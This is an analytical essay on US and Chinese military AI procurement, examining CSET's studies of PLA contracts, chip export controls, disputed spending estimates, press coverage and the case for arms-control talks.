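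*Silicon Twist*, a 2022 CSET study, examined 24 public contracts from 2020 and identified 97 AI chips, the processors that developers use to train machine-learning systems. Four American companies, Nvidia, Xilinx, Intel and Microsemi, had designed nearly all of them. The PLA bought through intermediaries, which are hard for regulators to track and easy to replace. It also bought finished AI systems from universities and private companies that themselves used American chips.

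CSET's researchers proposed controls based on a chip's technical features rather than on who is buying it. Such controls don't require exporters to know the final customer, but they also affect civilian buyers and need the cooperation of other countries that make chips.

The U.S. government tightened its chip controls later in 2022. Datenna's *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2024) reports that organizations with PLA ties did not acquire significantly fewer AI chips afterwards. The controls may still have worked, since buyers could have switched to Chinese chips or less advanced American ones.

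Universities are a harder case because many also do ordinary research with foreign partners. McFaul and colleagues checked the 51 universities that won at least two PLA contracts against a risk tracker from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. The tracker rated 14 as medium or low risk and omitted another eight. East China Normal University, which was rated low risk, won five contracts, including one for software that helps unmanned vehicles model their surroundings. McFaul's team warns against a blanket ban on working with Chinese universities because it could also damage American research.

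DOD has continued to add companies to its list of Chinese military companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD in June 2026. Asia Times says the list is meant to counter military-civil fusion by keeping such firms out of U.S. defense contracts and research funding. The list has 188 companies, while 1,560 organizations won at least one of the PLA's public AI contracts in 2023 and 2024.

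## What can the purchases tell us about military AI competition?

CSET's 2023 brief presented the procurement records only as a "snapshot" from an extraordinary period. CSET thought they offered concrete examples of AI systems ready for use or well advanced in development, and that they could help U.S. defense planners "when combined with other types of data and analysis". It also warned that any comparison has to account for the two countries' very different bureaucracies, arms industries and purchasing systems. In its summary, CSET mentions "technological competition with China" but not an arms race.

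### How the press used the brief

Reporters mostly cited the brief in stories about a race. The Wall Street Journal's 2023 story had the headline "China, U.S. Test Intelligent-Drone Swarms in Race for Military AI Dominance". In the passage that OODA Loop reproduced, the newspaper included CSET's caveats that the vehicle share applied only to "known contracts" and that these came from eight months of 2020, but did not mention the pandemic or CSET's warning that the findings might not hold more broadly.

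Bajak kept the same two limits in the 2024 Associated Press story, which compared the competition over drone swarms to the Cold War. Bajak also noted that secrecy makes it unclear which country has an edge. The story called the brief a study of "AI-related military spending", but CSET had counted contracts, not money.

PBS ran a shorter version of the story, Bajak's *Competition to field military drone swarms could fuel global arms race* (2024), that left out the CSET finding. The omission changes little in the argument for a race, because Bajak's main evidence was officials' statements, American drone programs and Chinese tests.

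The Economist's *Model major-general* (2024) used the brief to support a calmer conclusion. American officials had once feared that China's lax privacy rules and control over private companies would give the PLA better data, and therefore better algorithms and weapons. The article reported that these concerns had "mellowed" and cited CSET's finding of "comparable levels of attention". It called the study recent but did not mention that the contracts were from 2020. The finding also has little to do with the original fear, since two militaries can devote the same share of their contracts to image analysis while one has far better images to train on.

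### From similar purchases to an arms race

In an arms race, each side builds up its forces at least partly because the other does. To conclude from the brief that the United States and China are in one, a reader has to accept four claims:

1. The two militaries divided their AI contracts among uses in similar ways.
2. The contracts reflect what each military considered important.
3. The priorities are similar because each military was responding to the other.
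4. These responses lead both to buy more over time.

The brief supports the claim that the two militaries divided their AI purchases in similar ways, though with wide margins of error. It is reasonable to infer priorities from contracts, but secret purchases could change the result. The brief has no evidence about why the priorities are similar, and a single eight-month period cannot show whether either military was increasing its purchases.

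Rivalry is one possible explanation. Bajak reports that the U.S. government says it must keep pace with China, and quotes William Hartung of the Quincy Institute, who expects China to speed up if the United States does. According to The Economist, if one army uses AI to find and hit targets faster, its enemy may need AI to keep up.

Imitation could also explain similarities between U.S. and Chinese purchases. Fedasiuk and colleagues found that the PLA regards the United States as a "strong enemy" but also as a role model for AI development. A military may also copy a successful product without fearing the country it came from. For example, the ASN-301, a Chinese drone on the market, is a reverse-engineered copy of an Israeli weapon.

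The two militaries may also buy similar things because the same technology is available to both. In 2020 a PLA unit ordered a system for processing text in several languages from Glaucus-Tech, a Chinese company whose products run on processors from the American firm Nvidia. McFaul and Bresnick found that many of the Chinese language models PLA units have since requested were trained on American-designed chips. Once software can reliably sort satellite images, any military with too many to sort by hand has a reason to buy it. Stokes (2024) explains in *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition* that Beijing considers its modernization program necessary to keep pace with technological changes in warfare. That would be a reason to buy AI even if the United States bought none.

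According to The Economist, Britain's defence ministry uses neural networks to detect objects in satellite images, and its navy has tested a self-driving boat that hunts for mines. Britain is an American ally, so countries can buy similar military AI without being in an arms race with each other.

Rivalry, imitation and a shared market could all produce similar shares, so contract counts cannot distinguish between them. Individual contracts are more informative. In the South China Morning Post's *Chinese military may have an edge over US on artificial intelligence research*, Fedasiuk points to PLA purchases for tracking U.S. Navy ships and wargaming operations against Taiwan. Researchers at Beihang University have also published a detailed study of American drone swarms and how to defeat them. This is fairly strong evidence that part of China's military AI work is directed at the United States.

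A military that responds to a rival often buys something different from what the rival has. The United States has long had the advantage under water, and the PLA has responded partly by buying sensors that could find submarines. Rivalry can therefore make two militaries' purchases less alike, so a similar mix of purchases is weak evidence of rivalry.

A better test would follow both countries' contracts over several years, along with those of a third country such as Britain. If Chinese orders for defenses against swarms rose soon after American swarm tests, and British orders did not, rivalry would be the most likely explanation.

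### Did the two militaries spend the same amount on AI?

The claim that China and the United States spend about the same on military AI comes from the 2021 report, not the 2023 brief. Fedasiuk and colleagues estimated that the PLA spends at least $1.6 billion a year on AI and concluded that this was "likely on par" with what the U.S. military spends on it.

AI accounted for 343 of the 18,354 public contracts, or 1.9 percent. China's official defense budget for 2021 was $209 billion, and CSET assumed that 41 percent of it went to equipment, as in 2017, the last year with detailed figures. That gives about $86 billion for equipment, and 1.9 percent of that is $1.6 billion for AI.

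The estimate treats 1.9 percent, a share of contracts, as a share of money. This works only if the average AI contract is worth as much as the average equipment contract, and the prices in the report suggest that it is worth far less. The 205 AI contracts with a stated price totaled about $49 million, an average of $240,000 each. If the other 138 cost the same on average, and the PLA kept buying at the same rate all year, its public AI contracts would be worth about $123 million a year, or one-thirteenth of the estimate.

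343 contracts in eight months is about 515 a year. For the total to reach $1.6 billion, the average contract would have to cost $3.1 million, slightly more than the most expensive AI contract with a stated price. CSET doesn't claim to have found every contract, and any it missed would lower this average. But at the prices in the data, the PLA would have to sign about 13 times as many AI contracts as CSET found to reach $1.6 billion.

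An endnote explaining the estimate also contains an error. It gives the total for the 205 priced contracts as 3.5 billion yuan, or $49 million, but at the report's exchange rate of about seven yuan to the dollar, that would be $500 million. The dollar figure is correct, since 205 contracts averaging 1.7 million yuan come to about 350 million yuan. The yuan total is evidently ten times too high, but it was not used to calculate the $1.6 billion.

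Fedasiuk and colleagues call $1.6 billion a floor because the PLA's most expensive AI projects are probably secret and much of its AI money goes to research. The true figure may be higher, but most of the $1.6 billion is itself a guess about spending that nobody outside China can see, so it should not be called a floor. The estimate also depends on whose contracts are included. AI made up 5 percent of the public contracts awarded by the PLA's five service branches, and applying that share to the equipment budget would give $4.3 billion.

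The comparison's upper limit comes from an earlier CSET estimate that China spent no more than about $2.7 billion on defense-related AI research in 2018, "and possibly much less". That figure covers research, while the $1.6 billion estimate covers equipment purchases, so the two do not form a single range.

Another problem with the U.S. comparison is that the Chinese count includes drones and other autonomous vehicles, while most studies of U.S. spending count those separately from AI, according to an endnote in the paper. The result depends on whether the DOD count includes them too.

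| What the U.S. figure includes | PLA estimate | DOD estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI only | $1.6–2.7 billion | $0.8–1.3 billion |
| AI plus unmanned and autonomous systems | $1.6–2.7 billion | $2.5–4.8 billion |

China spends about twice as much as the United States by the narrower U.S. figure, but the United States spends at least 50 percent more than China by the broader one, which is closer to how CSET counted Chinese contracts. Excluding the Chinese vehicle contracts would reduce China's figure from $1.6 billion to about $1 billion, which is within the U.S. range for AI alone. That would support the claim of equal spending, but the calculation again assumes that contracts of every kind cost the same on average.

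News outlets covered the estimate but drew different conclusions from it. The Record's *China's PLA has made extraordinary progress in procuring AI for combat* reported that spending was "on par", while the South China Morning Post published the spending figures under a headline about a possible Chinese edge.

### Does China spend a larger share of its military budget on AI?

On 18 July 2023, Alexandr Wang told a House Armed Services subcommittee that the PLA spends 1 to 2 percent of its budget on AI, while DOD spends only 0.1 to 0.2 percent. Defense One's *US is losing AI edge to China, experts tell lawmakers* quoted the comparison. Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which prepares data for AI systems and had contracts with DOD, so the company stood to gain from higher U.S. spending.

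In *Man and Machine* (2024), the transcript of the House Armed Services Committee hearing, Representative Ro Khanna said he had understood that China spends almost ten times as large a share of its military budget on AI as the United States does. Wang said in the opening statement that China was on track to spend about three times as much on AI as the U.S. government that year. That figure compares total government spending rather than shares of military budgets. Wang cited no source for it in the opening statement, and Defense One gives none for the percentages.

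Wang's percentages may come from CSET's 2021 estimates, which give similar results. Those estimates put China's spending at $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion, or 0.8 to 1.3 percent of its $209 billion defense budget. U.S. spending on AI alone was $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion, or 0.1 to 0.2 percent of a DOD budget of about $715 billion. If so, Wang's comparison has the same problem with drones, because including unmanned and autonomous systems raises the U.S. share to between 0.3 and 0.7 percent and narrows the gap from about sevenfold to about twofold.

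Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, puts AI at roughly 1 percent of DOD's budget, according to the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, which is at least five times Wang's figure. A different year or a broader definition of AI could explain the difference, but either percentage is hard to interpret without knowing what spending it includes.

### U.S. purchases since 2023

The U.S. government now buys far more AI than it did in 2020. Denford and colleagues found that agencies had committed $7.2 billion under AI contracts from September 2023 to March 2026, up from $675 million in their previous study, which covered about 20 months rather than 30. If each total covers only its own period, annual spending rose about sevenfold.

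The contracts' potential value was much higher, at $91.8 billion, and DOD accounted for 98.9 percent of it. Potential value is the most the government could spend if it used every option and placed every order, and it had committed only about 8 percent of that amount. The study searched for "AI" in contract descriptions, so some of the growth may come from officials and vendors using the term more often. A large contract also counts in full even if AI is a small part of the work.

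Even so, labels alone are unlikely to explain an increase this large. The increase is better evidence of a buildup than anything in the 2023 brief, because it covers several years. Rivalry probably contributed, since the Trump administration's 2025 AI plan aims for "global AI dominance". But civilian spending was also growing fast. Denford and colleagues cite a projection that worldwide AI spending would rise by 44 percent in 2026, to $2.52 trillion.

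There is no comparable Chinese series. Denford's team found 1,319 DOD contracts, and McFaul's team found more than twice as many PLA award notices for 2023 and 2024, a somewhat shorter period. The two studies used different search methods and kinds of records, so the higher Chinese count does not mean China has overtaken the United States.

### Is the PLA learning faster?

Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul of CSET argue in *China's AI Arsenal* (Foreign Affairs, March 2026) that the speed of buying matters as well as the amount. They drew on thousands of PLA procurement requests from three years. According to The Decoder's summary, *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, the PLA is trying out AI for many purposes, including unmanned combat vehicles, ship tracking and cyber defense. Many of these systems may fail, but the researchers argue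 that rapid experiments help the PLA learn and improve, which could keep its gap with the U.S. military narrow.

This is plausible, and it is a reason to take small contracts seriously. A unit that spends $200,000 on a prototype and discards it after six months may learn more than one that waits five years for a finished system. But a unit learns from a failure only if it tests the product honestly, reports the result and passes it on. Procurement requests do not show whether any of this happens.

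The other half of the argument is that the United States buys too slowly. Experts at the July 2023 hearing named procurement as one of several major obstacles to military AI, according to C4ISRNET's *Sluggish procurement stalling Pentagon progress on AI, experts say* (2023). But in the more recent contracts, most of the U.S. government's AI vendors have only one or two, so Denford and colleagues think the government is itself still experimenting. The United States may also be starting many experiments, but have more trouble turning the successful ones into equipment that troops use.

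Britain is an example of how that can happen. In late 2021 its navy asked technology companies for a better way to coordinate commandos, drones and missiles, and a group of them demonstrated a working system within 12 weeks. The Economist reported in 2024 that internal politics and the rules for approving new technology had since slowed the project, and that its second version had received only £10 million.

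Bresnick and colleagues want the Pentagon to work more closely with leading AI companies and embed their engineers and data scientists in the military. That may be difficult. Denford's team reports that Anthropic refused in 2026 to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and that the defense secretary then labeled the company a supply chain risk.

### Buying, fielding and using well

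A purchase gives a military an advantage only if working products reach its units and the units use them better than their opponents use theirs. In June 2024, Jacob Stokes told The Economist that none of the PLA's weapons appeared to have "meaningful levels of autonomy enabled by AI". Nearly four years earlier, the PLA had signed more AI contracts for vehicles than for anything else.

Some of what a military needs is hard to buy. Fedasiuk and colleagues note that the PLA has struggled to obtain certain data for its weapons, such as the radar signatures of targets, partly because it has little operational experience. Bresnick doubts that the PLA has enough technical talent and thinks its centralized decision-making could make AI advice less useful to commanders. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, CSET concluded that it was hard to establish where either military stood in developing and adopting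 AI.

The United States also has difficulties with military AI. By May 2024, Maven was producing large numbers of detections for U.S. forces but still struggled with hard cases such as partly hidden weapons. A RAND study found that software for predicting repairs to one type of Air Force plane could save $25 million a month, though it did worse with parts that rarely fail. Results like these show how useful a system is, which can't be learned from a contract.

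Scharre calls the contest between the two countries an "adoption competition" rather than a spending race. In Bajak's story, Scharre judged them roughly equal in drone swarms and thought the harder problem for both was using a swarm effectively. On this view, training and organization could matter more than the number of drones. In one American exercise, a commander with 20 minutes of training managed 45 drones for two and a half hours.

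### Should the two countries negotiate?

Probasco and colleagues recommend that the United States prepare to counter Chinese decision support systems and talk with China about using such systems responsibly. For defense, they propose investing in deception, resilience and ways to defeat Chinese sensors. They also want U.S. planners to rethink how they signal in a crisis, because the PLA wants AI that interprets large amounts of public information. A U.S. statement meant to reassure Chinese leaders might reach them only after software had analyzed it.

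The case for talks is that neither government wants a software error to start a war. Some PLA officers and defense engineers have worried that AI could make command systems more vulnerable and leave less time to respond to an attack, according to earlier CSET research cited by Fedasiuk and colleagues. Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison argued that the United States and China had to set limits before each built AI into its security structure.

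Binding limits would be hard to agree on and harder to enforce. Governments define autonomous weapons differently, and China has publicly called for a ban but defines what it would cover extremely narrowly. Much of a drone's autonomy is in its software, so an inspector could not judge it from the outside, and an update could change it overnight. Scharre considers a total ban unrealistic because the military incentives are so strong. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to set up working groups on AI safety, but five months later Bajak reported that the effort had become a lower priority than the competition over drones.

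Probasco and colleagues also think binding commitments are unlikely, but they expect continued talks to help establish norms and minimum technical standards. For example, the two governments could discuss how to test decision support software before using it in a crisis, without disclosing how much of it they had bought.
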